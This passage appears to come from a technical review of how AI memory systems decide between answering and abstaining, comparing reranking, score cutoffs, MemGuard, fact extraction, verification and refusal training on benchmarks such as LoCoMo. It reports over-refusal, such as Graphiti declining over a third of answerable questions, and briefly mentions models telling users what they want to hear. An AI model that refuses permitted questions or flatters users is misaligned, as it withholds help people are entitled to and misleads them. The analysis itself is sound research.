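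The gain from reranking depends heavily on how much the prompt can hold. It shrank from 17.4 points with three items to 1.5 with twenty, and from 9.1 to 1.1 on LongMemEval. This could explain why two earlier results differ. In *SmartSearch* (Derehag, Calva and Ghiurau, 2026), the search found 98.6% of the evidence, but without ranking, only 22.5% of it remained after the results were cut to fit a limited prompt. In An's tests, a reranker added only 2.9 points on LoCoMo and 0.6 on LongMemEval. *SmartSearch* keeps about one candidate in seven, while An's reranked baseline keeps half, so the order matters much less in An's tests.

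### Where the evidence drops out

Sharma and Lall checked whether the turns containing the evidence reached the answer model for 1,388 ordinary questions. For 11.5% of the questions, none of those turns was on the 30-turn shortlist. For another 9.2%, at least one was shortlisted but Jev kept none of them. So for about a fifth of the questions, the prompt may contain only distractors even though evidence exists, as in the altered pottery case.

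Jev was worst at questions that needed an inference or outside knowledge, dropping all the shortlisted evidence 31.4% of the time, compared with 22.7% for questions about time. A turn that only establishes when something happened doesn't look relevant by itself, but the hobby question could depend on such a turn because it concerns the spring.

One of the missed questions asks where a speaker named Audrey got her dog Pixie. The answer is in the turn "I got lucky finding a breeder nearby that has the dogs I wanted", which doesn't mention Pixie. Turns that do mention Pixie filled the shortlist, and the answer model replied that the memories didn't contain the answer. It didn't invent one, although the prompt was full of text about Pixie. Engram v2 had rewritten the turn as a fact about Audrey finding a breeder, and its search found that fact.

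After seeing these results, the researchers tried a shortlist of 150 turns. This list included at least one piece of evidence for 97.9% of questions, and Jev dropped all of the evidence for only 0.9%. Accuracy rose to 81.5%, with prompts of about 2,000 tokens. They didn't report how this version did on the adversarial questions, where a larger pool would also give the reranker more distractors.

### Returning fewer items

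Lowering k leaves less room for distractors in the prompt, but it can also reduce correct answers to ordinary questions. In the table above, plain search abstained 15.8 points more often with three items than with twenty, but its accuracy on ordinary questions was 16.2 points lower. Mem0 and engram v2 showed the same tradeoff, with smaller changes. Ha and colleagues also found it on LoCoMo when they varied k in their own memory system.

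The pattern has exceptions. When GPT-4o mini did the reranking, abstention was higher with twenty items than with three. On LongMemEval, plain search correctly abstained on 43.3% of the unanswerable questions with three items and 70.0% with twenty, while its accuracy on the other questions rose from 57.7% to 72.8%. The abstention figures differ by only eight questions, but the change is in the opposite direction to the one on LoCoMo.

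One possible reason is that a small k removes some distractors but can also remove the text that shows the remaining ones are distractors. LongMemEval's unanswerable questions come with near misses, such as the niece's cake in the question about an uncle's party. Sharma and Lall stored single turns, so three retrieved turns might describe the cake without saying whose party it was, whereas twenty would be more likely to include the niece. The same could happen with the gift chat if the turn about booking a class reached the prompt and the turn about the sister didn't.

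### Refusing when the best match is weak

A minimum score would let the search return nothing. No cutoff can work perfectly when some distractors score higher than some of the evidence, but one might still be a good compromise. In the most direct test, which is in An's study, the system stored LoCoMo as 512-character pieces of the original text and refused to answer whenever the reranker's best score fell below the minimum.

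| Minimum score | Adversarial questions refused | Ordinary questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 43.1% |
| 0.1 | 55.6% | 25.3% |
| 0.2 | 59.2% | 21.9% |
| 0.3 | 63.5% | 17.9% |

Even the lowest cutoff reduced accuracy on ordinary questions by 17.8 points. By the same calculation as for reranking, it raises the overall score only if more than about 28% of questions are unanswerable. Raising the cutoff from 0.1 to 0.3 is a worse trade-off, since it increases refusal by 7.9 points but lowers accuracy by 7.4 points.

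The jump from 10.8% to 55.6% at the first step is suspiciously large compared with the later ones. When adding the cutoff, An also removed a prompt rule that discouraged the model from refusing. If the run without a cutoff still had that rule, some of the jump came from the prompt rather than the cutoff. The drawback may also be smaller in everyday use than these results suggest, because the 699 ordinary questions leave out the 841 that need only a single fact, which this kind of search handles much better. A cutoff still seems to trade one kind of error for another, but the exact ratio is uncertain.

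A lower cutoff or a larger k doesn't reliably recover the lost evidence either. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) replayed LongMemEval histories through Mem0 and examined 18 needed memories that Mem0 never retrieved. Their median rank was 139 out of 291, near the middle of the store, and their cosine similarities ranged from 0.45 to 0.60. A cutoff low enough to admit them all would also admit a large part of the store.

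Other tests of cutoffs did not measure abstention. *CALMem* (2026) reports that raising the minimum similarity from 0.25 to 0.35 increased the relevant share of the top five results from 54% to 69%. At the final setting of 0.40, however, exact identifiers fell below the cutoff, and a search for a ticket number such as "JIRA-1234" succeeded only about 5% of the time. Pulipaka and colleagues tried minimum similarities from 0 to 0.6. Higher minimums reduced both the leakage of irrelevant memories into replies and models' tendency to tell users what they want to hear, but they led to more failures on tasks where a memory would have helped.

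*The Geometry of Agent Memory* (2026) tested whether the similarity of the nearest turn predicts how a judge grades the answer to an adversarial question. Similarity predicted the grade only weakly, scoring 0.612 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the answer model saw only the 15 least similar turns, the judge marked just 0.3% of its 1,986 answers correct, although 446 of the questions call for abstention. The judge therefore probably didn't count abstentions as correct, and may have used the false answers as the key, so it is unclear what the 0.612 means.

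Some designers still want a cutoff. *REMORA* (2026) describes a voice assistant that helps people recall personal information, in which the answer model reports when the retrieved records are insufficient. The paper calls this a weaker guarantee than a minimum search score, which would make abstention independent of the answer model, and names adding one as the main improvement left to make. A cutoff does provide that independence, but in An's test it also blocked many questions that the answer model would have got right.

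One of An's baselines does no searching and gives GPT-4o only the last five turns of the history. On LongMemEval, it correctly abstained on 28 of the 30 unanswerable questions, compared with 21 for plain search and 14 for the more elaborate search over the original text. It answered only 31 of the 470 ordinary questions correctly, so it is too inaccurate to use. But the result suggests that GPT-4o rarely invents an answer when it has so little context, and that the retrieved text causes a good part of the confabulation. The comparison is small, and the prompts may have differed in other ways.

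### Sorting memories by type

Ha and colleagues propose a more selective search. Their system, MemGuard, starts from the idea that memories about the same subject can play different roles, and that a search by similarity alone mixes them up. It works in these steps:

1. A language model splits each conversation into small memories and gives every one a title, details, a date and exactly one type. Semantic memories are stable facts, episodic memories are events, and procedural memories are rules for how to behave.
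2. The model rereads the conversation once and adds anything it missed.
3. It records links between related memories, such as a link from an event to a fact that bears on it.
4. Each type has its own store. The system compares a new memory with the 20 most relevant ones in the same store, then adds it, updates an old memory, or skips it. An event therefore can't overwrite a fact.
5. When a question arrives, a model estimates how useful each type will be and divides the search budget accordingly.
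6. The system follows the links from the memories it found, scores everything again, and keeps the best results.

In step 5, the number of memories from type τ is

k_τ = ⌊w_τ K⌋

where w_τ is the weight of that type, the weights add up to 1, and K is the total budget of 20. With weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the search takes ten facts, eight events and two rules. In step 6, a memory's similarity to the question is multiplied by 0.85 for each link after the first, so distant connections count for less.

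On LoCoMo's adversarial questions, MemGuard scored 89.46% with GPT-4o mini as the answer model, against 68.83% for A-Mem, a system that stores memories as linked notes. The category scores imply that MemGuard also answered about 71% of the ordinary questions correctly, against about 53% for A-Mem, so its lead didn't come from declining more often in general. With GPT-4.1 mini, the adversarial scores were 75.11% and 64.35%, which cut the lead by about half, although the judge also changed.

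A-Mem, the only other system in that comparison with an adversarial score, put an average of 7,244 tokens of memories into the prompt, compared with MemGuard's 1,297. Since MemGuard did worse on adversarial questions when it retrieved more, part of its lead may come from the shorter text rather than the sorting. On LoCoMo's ordinary questions alone, MemGuard scored about 4 points below MemOS. Ha and colleagues describe MemGuard's overall score as within 0.27 points of MemOS's, but only MemGuard's includes the adversarial questions.

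The results on HaluMem are less encouraging. MemGuard's saved memories were 89.5% accurate, compared with 61.9% for the next best system, but it hallucinated slightly more answers than MemOS (16.3% against 15.2%) and gave fewer correct ones (59.5% against 67.2%). MemGuard was at some disadvantage because it used GPT-4.1 mini, while the others used the larger GPT-4o. The judges also differed, and when Ha and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-4o on a fifth of the data, the saved memories were 74.5% accurate. They point out that the method doesn't control how the answer model uses good memories.

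The parts of MemGuard also depend on one another. On PerLTQA, another set of questions about personal memories, using separate stores alone lowered accuracy from 76.3% to 69.7%. Dividing the budget by type raised it to 74.2%, and adding the links raised it to 79.4%. Ha and colleagues didn't repeat this breakdown for unanswerable questions, so it's unclear which part helps the model abstain. MemGuard is also slow at adding memories. Ten took 17.8 seconds on average, while the published figure for MemOS is about 0.2 seconds. Searching took 0.65 seconds, which is close to other systems.

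Sorting by type would probably not be enough in the pottery case. The gift chat and a chat about the user's own class are both events, so they would go into the same store. They differ in whose class it was, and MemGuard preserves that only if the model writes it into the details.

### Facts instead of original text

Extracting facts changes what the search can return and seems to increase abstention by leaving things out. An compared extracted facts with the original text of LoCoMo, using the same search, reranker and answer model for both. With the facts, the model correctly abstained on 15.0% of adversarial questions, against 6.5% with the original text, but its accuracy on ordinary questions was only 28.0%, against 43.9%. An's explanation is that the original text usually contains the misleading statement and the model repeats it, whereas the facts more often contain nothing the model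 could assert. Storing both kept most of the original text's accuracy but less than half of the extra abstentions.

Sharma and Lall found a much smaller loss of accuracy. Their main registered test gave the answer model about 250 tokens from either engram v2's facts or the original turns. The facts scored 77.5% and the turns 77.0%, and they could rule out a difference of more than 3 points in favour of the facts. When Sharma regraded the disputed answers without knowing which system had written them, the gap widened to between 1.7 and 2.6 points. Extracting the facts cost about 3,000 times as much as storing the turns. With three items, engram v2 also abstained more often than the reranked turns (59.8% against 54.1%), a difference in the same direction as An's. Engram v2 keeps a quotation from the source with each fact, which may be why it lost so little accuracy.

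### Keeping only the relevant passages

Another way to shorten the prompt is to wait for the question and then cut each retrieved session down to the relevant passages. *Where to Look and What to Use* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a system called MemLoc. It first ranks sessions by comparing the question with six versions of each one, including the full text, a summary and a list of events. It gives more weight to the versions that clearly single out a few sessions, and it also follows links between similar or consecutive sessions. A small model trained for this task then reads the best sessions, picks out the numbered passages that bear on the question, and uses them to rerank the sessions. GPT-4o mini writes the answer.

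| Text given to the answer model | LongMemEval, short | LongMemEval, long | LoCoMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected passages only | 56.6% | 36.4% | 41.3% |
| Full sessions, no selection | 65.6% | 44.2% | 45.9% |
| Full sessions, reranked, with passage numbers | 67.2% | 51.8% | 57.4% |

Giving the model only the selected passages worked worse than skipping selection. MemLoc therefore keeps the sessions whole and uses the selected passages as pointers. This scored 10.6 to 16.1 points higher than using the passages alone. On LoCoMo, most of the improvement came from reranking the sessions, and the passage numbers added only 0.4 points.

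Wang and colleagues report no separate results for unanswerable questions. Cutting could well make confabulation more likely if it removed the mention of the sister from the gift chat. The training doesn't guard against this, because it rewards the small model for recall, and extra selections don't lower recall.

Distractors seem to lower accuracy on answerable questions less when the retrieved text is short and contains the right facts. *RENDER* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models the same LongMemEval information in different forms. Adding nine distractors lowered average accuracy by 8.8 points when the models read the raw conversation, but by only 1.5 points when they read brief entries like those in ChatGPT's memory. However, the researchers wrote the entries from turns they knew contained the evidence, which a real system can't do. They also counted every abstention as wrong.

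Si and colleagues also found that the form of the text can stop a model from answering at all. GPT-5.2 Pro and two small Gemini models answered none of the questions when the information came as a formal record with fields for blocked entries and abstention. The same models got 45% to 53% right when it came as brief sentences. GPT-5.2 Pro got 77% right when given the content of the formal record in a simpler prompt, so the instructions around the text mattered as well as its format. Gemini 3 Flash, by contrast, answered 22% of the time when the record had not settled the answer, and was never right.

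## Checking the evidence before answering

No search design tested so far removes every distractor, so the answer model still has to detect when the retrieved text lacks the answer. Changing the model's prompt is the easiest way to improve this detection.

### Taking notes first

Chain-of-Note is a prompting technique that Yu and colleagues introduced in 2023. The model first writes down what is relevant to the question from each retrieved item, then reasons from these notes. For the gift chat, a good note would be "The user was considering a pottery class as a present for their sister." With that sentence just before the answer, the model is less likely to treat the class as the user's own hobby. A careless note, such as "pottery class", would leave out that the class was for the sister, as a careless extractor does.

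Wu and colleagues tested a version of evidence checking on LongMemEval. One prompt asked the model to answer from the relevant chat history, and the other told it to extract all the relevant information first. They gave five models either the evidence sessions alone or the full history from the benchmark's short version, about 115,000 tokens.

| Model | Evidence only, direct | Evidence only, with notes | Full history, direct | Full history, with notes |
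|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.0% | 92.4% | 60.6% | 64.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.4% | 84.8% | 33.4% | 28.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.0% | 71.0% | 45.4% | 42.0% |
| Phi-3 14B | 70.2% | 72.2% | 38.0% | 34.4% |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 66.0% | 65.2% | 34.2% | 32.4% |

Notes helped the two strongest models when the prompt held only evidence, but on the full history they helped only GPT-4o, possibly because the researchers limited replies to 800 tokens, which leaves little room for notes on about 50 sessions. The small losses may not be reliable, though. In a second set of results, Phi-3.5 Mini gained 4 points from notes on the full history instead of losing 2, and four other models also gained, by 0.2 to 12.4 points.

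The prompt's layout mattered too. With notes, all the main models did better when the sessions were in JSON, a structured data format, than in ordinary text. JSON didn't consistently help without notes. For GPT-4o, the best and worst combinations of notes and format differed by up to 10 points, even though the prompt contained all the evidence and nothing else.

The experiment provides little evidence about confabulation. Neither prompt included the option to decline, and declining is the right response to only 30 of the 500 questions. Even if the model went from always inventing an answer to always abstaining on those 30, its total score would rise by only 6 points.

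### Telling the model that it may decline

An explicit instruction to abstain adds only a few words to the prompt. In Setiawan's test, it worked almost perfectly when the passages lacked the answer, but much less well when one of them contained a planted wrong answer. In MemTrace, a unified prompt made two systems abstain far more often on unanswerable questions but correct fewer false premises.

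Such an instruction can also fail almost completely. In *REMem*, Shu, Jonnalagedda and colleagues (2026) instructed memory systems to write "no information available" when LoCoMo's conversations did not contain the answer. With GPT-4.1-mini as the answer model, Mem0 declined only 8.1% of the 446 adversarial questions. Sharma and Lall had found that Mem0 with GPT-4o mini correctly abstained on 54% to 60% of a sample of these questions. The studies used different models, prompts, settings and scoring, so it is hard to say which difference mattered most.

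### Checking whether the text is sufficient

A system can also ask a model whether the retrieved text is sufficient before asking for an answer. Joren and colleagues wrote a prompt that has the model list the smaller questions it would need to settle, including any assumptions hidden in the original question, then answer them and decide whether the text is sufficient. For the hobby question, the list might include "Did the user say they had taken up a hobby?" and "Who was the pottery class for?"

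With one worked example in the prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the human labels on 93% of the 115 pairs. The published precision and recall imply that it wrongly judged only about four of the insufficient texts to be sufficient. Yet when the same model had to answer the questions, it answered half of those with insufficient text. It could usually recognize that the text was insufficient when asked directly, which fits Nguyen and colleagues' finding that models have signals that a question is unanswerable but don't act on them.

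As an alternative to declining whenever the verdict is "insufficient", Joren and colleagues propose selective generation, which combines the verdict with the model's confidence in its answer. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, estimates the probability of a wrong answer:

P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bc + ds))

Here c is the confidence score, and s is 1 if the text is sufficient and 0 if it isn't. The numbers a, b and d come from fitting the formula to questions with known results. The system declines to answer when the estimated risk is above a limit that the developer sets. With the three-point penalty for wrong answers described earlier, the best limit is 25% if the estimates are accurate.

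To measure an open model's confidence, the researchers sampled 20 answers to each question and asked the model five more times whether the answer was correct. This would be too expensive with commercial models, so they asked those models for their two most likely answers and a probability for each. A smaller model, FLAMe, labeled whether the retrieved context was sufficient to answer each question.

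They judged the method by its selective accuracy, the share of given answers that are right. If a system answers 70 of 100 questions and gets 56 right, its selective accuracy is 80%. Adding the sufficiency label improved selective accuracy by 2% to 10% compared with using confidence alone while answering the same share of questions. The gain exceeded 10% for Gemma 2 27B on HotpotQA when it answered only the questions it was most likely to get right, and 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro when it answered about 70% of the questions. For Gemma on MuSiQue, the fitted weight d was zero, so the label made no difference.

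These results come from general knowledge questions. For personal facts, declining whenever the checker labels the text insufficient may work better, because the model would lose few correct answers. The result would then depend on the checker's accuracy. FLAMe matched the human labels on 88% of the pairs, and its precision implies that it accepted about ten insufficient texts, compared with Gemini's four. It also processed the text in pieces of 1,600 tokens and labeled the whole text sufficient if any piece was sufficient. This method could wrongly label the text insufficient when a question needs facts from two sessions in different pieces.

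Confidence, measured by how closely repeated answers agree, may be a poor guide when the answer is an invented personal fact. In *Route to Remember*, Fang, Yin and colleagues (2026) sampled five answers to each question from a model trained on a user's history. On questions about things the user never mentioned, accuracy was 97.1% when the samples agreed almost completely but 40.4% when they agreed perfectly. The model worded real refusals in slightly different ways, whereas it could repeat an invented value exactly.

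### Checking the drafted answer

Fang and colleagues therefore check the answer itself, with a method they call verify-then-regenerate. In their system, the first answer doesn't come from retrieved text. They train a small set of extra parameters, called an adapter, for each user, so the model can recall that user's history without searching. The adapter also makes the model invent facts that the user never mentioned. The check works in these steps:

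1. The model with the adapter drafts an answer.
2. The system searches a separate store of extracted facts twice, once with the question and once with the draft answer, and takes the top five results each time.
3. A verifier compares the draft with the facts found by the second search and labels it supported, conflicting or unsupported.
4. If the draft is supported, the system returns it. Otherwise, the original model, without the adapter, writes a new answer from both sets of results.

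Searching with the draft is useful because a statement such as "The user took up pottery" resembles a stored fact more closely than a question does. The same check could also be applied to the answer of an ordinary model that reads retrieved text. The table shows what the check would do with the hobby question if every step worked as intended.

| Case | Draft answer | What the second search finds | Verdict | Final reply |
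|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hobby in the history | Pottery | Gift chat | Unsupported | No record of a hobby |
| Birdwatching missed by the first search | Pottery | Gift chat | Unsupported | No record of a hobby |
| Birdwatching missed by the first search | Birdwatching | Birdwatching session | Supported | Birdwatching |
| False fact in the store | Pottery | "User took up pottery" | Supported | Pottery |

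In the second row, the check replaces an invention with an omission, which is better but still not the right answer. In the last row, the false answer passes the check. A system could reduce that risk by checking drafts against the user's original words instead of extracted facts.

Fang and colleagues tested the method on LoCoMo with Qwen3.5-9B. The table compares the method with the adapter alone, an adapter trained the usual way on example answers, and three systems that put text in the prompt.

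| System | Single-hop | Temporal | Multi-hop | Open-domain | Adversarial | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 74.7% | 7.2% | 30.1% | 31.2% | 2.5% | 39.1% |
| All extracted facts | 69.3% | 61.7% | 33.3% | 32.3% | 3.4% | 46.4% |
| Search over facts | 46.1% | 40.2% | 18.8% | 31.2% | 4.7% | 31.3% |
| Adapter, ordinary training | 23.7% | 10.3% | 13.1% | 14.6% | 11.7% | 16.9% |
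| Adapter | 70.2% | 61.3% | 33.5% | 25.0% | 10.6% | 46.9% |
| Adapter with check | 69.2% | 57.4% | 28.6% | 21.1% | 73.1% | 60.4% |

The check raised the adversarial score from 10.6% to 73.1%. Scores fell by 1.0 to 4.9 points in all four categories the adapter already answered, contrary to the paper's claim that the check did not hurt them. The entire overall gain therefore came from the adversarial questions.

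It's also unclear how much of that gain comes from the verifier. The regenerated answers come from the same base model that scored 4.7% when it answered from search results. The second search or a different prompt for regeneration may have produced much of the gain. To find out, researchers could give the plain search system the regeneration prompt and leave out the verifier.

The results on HaluMem are less dramatic. On its questions about things the user never mentioned, the check raised the adapter's score from 81.7% to 99.4%. Plain search already scored 89.1% on these questions, but only 4.7% on LoCoMo's adversarial questions. LoCoMo's questions are built around something true of the other speaker, so the gap may show how much harder such near misses are, although differences in prompts or grading could also contribute. Fang and colleagues found that about a fifth of the adapter's answers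 counted as inventions on the HaluMem questions were valid refusals that the judge had marked wrong, so the true gain from the check is somewhat smaller.

The check can also make a correct answer wrong. In the larger HaluMem test, which repeats questions as the facts get older, the check regenerated 3,434 answers, correcting 814 and turning 277 correct ones into wrong ones. The grades may also be noisy, since the share marked correct rose from 61.8% to 65.6% even among answers the system had supposedly left unchanged.

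Answering all the questions in that larger test took 1.8 GPU-hours with the check, compared with 1.0 for the adapter alone and 0.9 for plain search. Preparing the adapters takes more compute than answering. It required about twice as many input tokens as building the searchable store, plus the training itself. An assistant that already searches its history could add the check without an adapter, but it would still need a second search, a verdict and often a second answer.

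### Training for the wrong target

Training takes more work at the start but need not add any steps when the user asks a question. Amiraz and colleagues trained more resistant models using the passages that had misled models most in their earlier tests. They paired each of 800 questions from Natural Questions with five passages. For half of the questions, one passage was relevant and four were strong distractors; for the rest, all five were distractors. The models were always trained to give the correct answer. The table compares this method with training on ordinary search results, using Llama-3.1-8B tested on other questions from the same dataset.

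| Training passages | Accuracy, no relevant passage | Accuracy, relevant passage | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 12.8% | 56.7% | 40.3% |
| Search results | 21.0% | 62.4% | 46.9% |
| Reranked search results | 19.9% | 63.2% | 47.0% |
| Hard distractors | 32.0% | 59.8% | 49.4% |

Training with hard distractors helped most when the prompt contained no relevant passage. When the prompt did contain one, this training still beat no training, but accuracy was 2.6 to 3.4 points lower than with the other two kinds. The benefit carried over to TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions not used in the training, where accuracy without a relevant passage rose from 39.8% to 68.9%.

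Training on 800 questions can't have taught the model the answers to thousands of others. It more likely taught the model to ignore misleading passages and answer from parametric knowledge. This is appropriate when the question is about when a cartoon first aired, but not when it is about the user's hobby. A model trained this way might correctly ignore the gift chat but then guess "running", because it has learned to answer even when every passage is irrelevant. The training prompt was for "a single concise answer" and included no option to decline.

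For personal facts, the same kind of training example needs a different target: when all the passages are distractors, the model should learn to reply that it has no record. It also needs examples that include the evidence alongside distractors, or it may learn to decline every time.

Joren and colleagues' attempt to train a model with "I don't know" answers failed, perhaps because of the mix of training examples. On HotpotQA, only 44% of the 2,000 training examples had sufficient text, leaving about 1,120 that didn't. The researchers changed the target answer to "I don't know" in 400 examples. Even when they chose all 400 from those with insufficient text, about 720 examples still trained the model to answer without enough evidence.

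Fang and colleagues provide more recent evidence that refusal examples can work. Their training data includes questions about details that a user never gave, with a refusal as the target answer. In a test with ordinary training, the model trained on these examples correctly declined 88.4% of such questions. Without the refusal examples, it declined only 0.8% after 100 training steps and 3.4% after 200.

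The refusal examples also lowered accuracy. Without them, accuracy on basic facts rose from 14.6% to 24.6% after the same 100 steps, and accuracy on questions that combine several facts rose from 10.6% to 19.2%. In a smaller test, doubling the number of refusal and correction examples improved refusals by about 5 points but lowered accuracy on the combined-fact questions from 33% to 22%.

Even after this training, the main adapter seldom declined to answer when it had forgotten a fact. As the facts got older, it forgot many of them, and its hallucination rate rose from 33.0% to more than 50%. It still refused most questions about details the user had never mentioned, so it seems to have learned which kinds of question to decline rather than how to tell when it lacked an answer. Its prompt contained no retrieved text, so these results don't show whether refusal examples would keep a model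 from being misled by the gift chat.

### Refusing too often

The opposite mistake is to withhold a fact that the user did provide. Shu and colleagues measured both errors on all 1,986 LoCoMo questions. Their system, REMem, stores dated summaries of events alongside short facts, and a language model can search them several times before answering. They compared it with Mem0 and with Graphiti, which links facts in a graph and records when they were true. The refusal counts below follow from the published rates.

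| System | Unanswerable questions refused (of 446) | Answerable questions refused (of 1,540) | Share of refusals that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphiti | 373 | 581 | 38.9% |
| REMem | 253 | 91 | 73.3% |
| Mem0 | 36 | 54 | 40.0% |

Graphiti refused the most unanswerable questions, but it also refused more than a third of the answerable ones. Compared with REMem, it gave about 120 fewer unsupported answers but refused 490 more answerable questions. A developer would have to consider an unsupported answer about four times as bad as an unnecessary refusal to prefer Graphiti. If only one question in ten were unanswerable, instead of more than one in five as in LoCoMo, an unsupported answer would have to be about 11 times as bad.

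These counts overstate the harm from refusing, because some of the refused questions would otherwise have received wrong answers. If the search missed the birdwatching session, for example, a refusal is better than "pottery". But in a sample of 100 of REMem's errors on LoCoMo, 18 were refusals even though the search had returned the answer. Another 46 were errors such as choosing the wrong detail from the right material. Asked for Nate's favorite video game, REMem answered "Catan", one of his other interests, instead of "Xenoblade Chronicles". Making the system refuse more readily might prevent some of these mistakes, but it could also lead to more refusals when the search has returned the answer.

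Mem0 declined almost all of MemTrace's unanswerable questions but few of LoCoMo's here. The LoCoMo questions contain near misses, and the two tests also used different answer models and prompts. A refusal rate therefore reflects the questions, answer model and prompt as well as the memory system.

### What a score of 99.6% measures

In *Synthius-Mem*, Gadzhiev and Kislov (2026) describe their company's memory system of the same name, which extracts facts about a person and sorts them into six categories, such as biography, work and preferences. The system refused or hedged on 440 of 442 adversarial questions in LoCoMo, which they report as 99.6% "adversarial robustness".

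The simpler systems in the same test also scored highly on the adversarial questions. Plain embedding search scored 95.9%, a system that kept only the last 20 turns scored 96.5%, and one that relied mainly on summaries scored 97.7%. The last two got only 31.3% and 27.9% of all questions right, and Gadzhiev and Kislov acknowledge that they did well on the adversarial ones by refusing by default. Synthius-Mem beat plain search by about 16 questions, but the comparison isn't controlled, because Synthius-Mem used GPT-4.1-mini to write its answers and the simpler systems used Gemini 3 Flash.

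The score also can't be compared with the 73.1% for verify-then-regenerate. Systems that read the full conversation scored 87.8% on the adversarial questions in Gadzhiev and Kislov's test but 2.5% in Fang and colleagues'. The two systems had the same basic design, so most of this large gap must come from the models, prompts or grading.

Unlike the two systems that refuse by default, Synthius-Mem also answered most of the ordinary questions. Its overall score of 94.37% implies that it got about 93% of them right. If Penfield Labs is right that about 6% of the ordinary answer keys are faulty, that is close to the maximum of about 94% that an accurate judge should allow. However, Gadzhiev and Kislov used only 1,371 of the 1,540 ordinary questions, and those they left out may include some with faulty keys.

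Synthius-Mem's separate profiles for the two speakers probably do help. It answers questions about Caroline from Caroline's profile alone, which removes much of the misleading material for LoCoMo's adversarial questions before the model answers. The pottery case would be harder because the sister isn't a speaker and has no profile, and the chat about her gift is part of the user's history. The extractor would have to record that the class was for the sister.

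Synthius-Mem also leaves out minor details to keep the profiles small, and it scored only 57.66% on questions about those details. A remark about seeing two goldfinches could easily be left out, and the assistant might then tell a birdwatcher that it has no record of their hobby.
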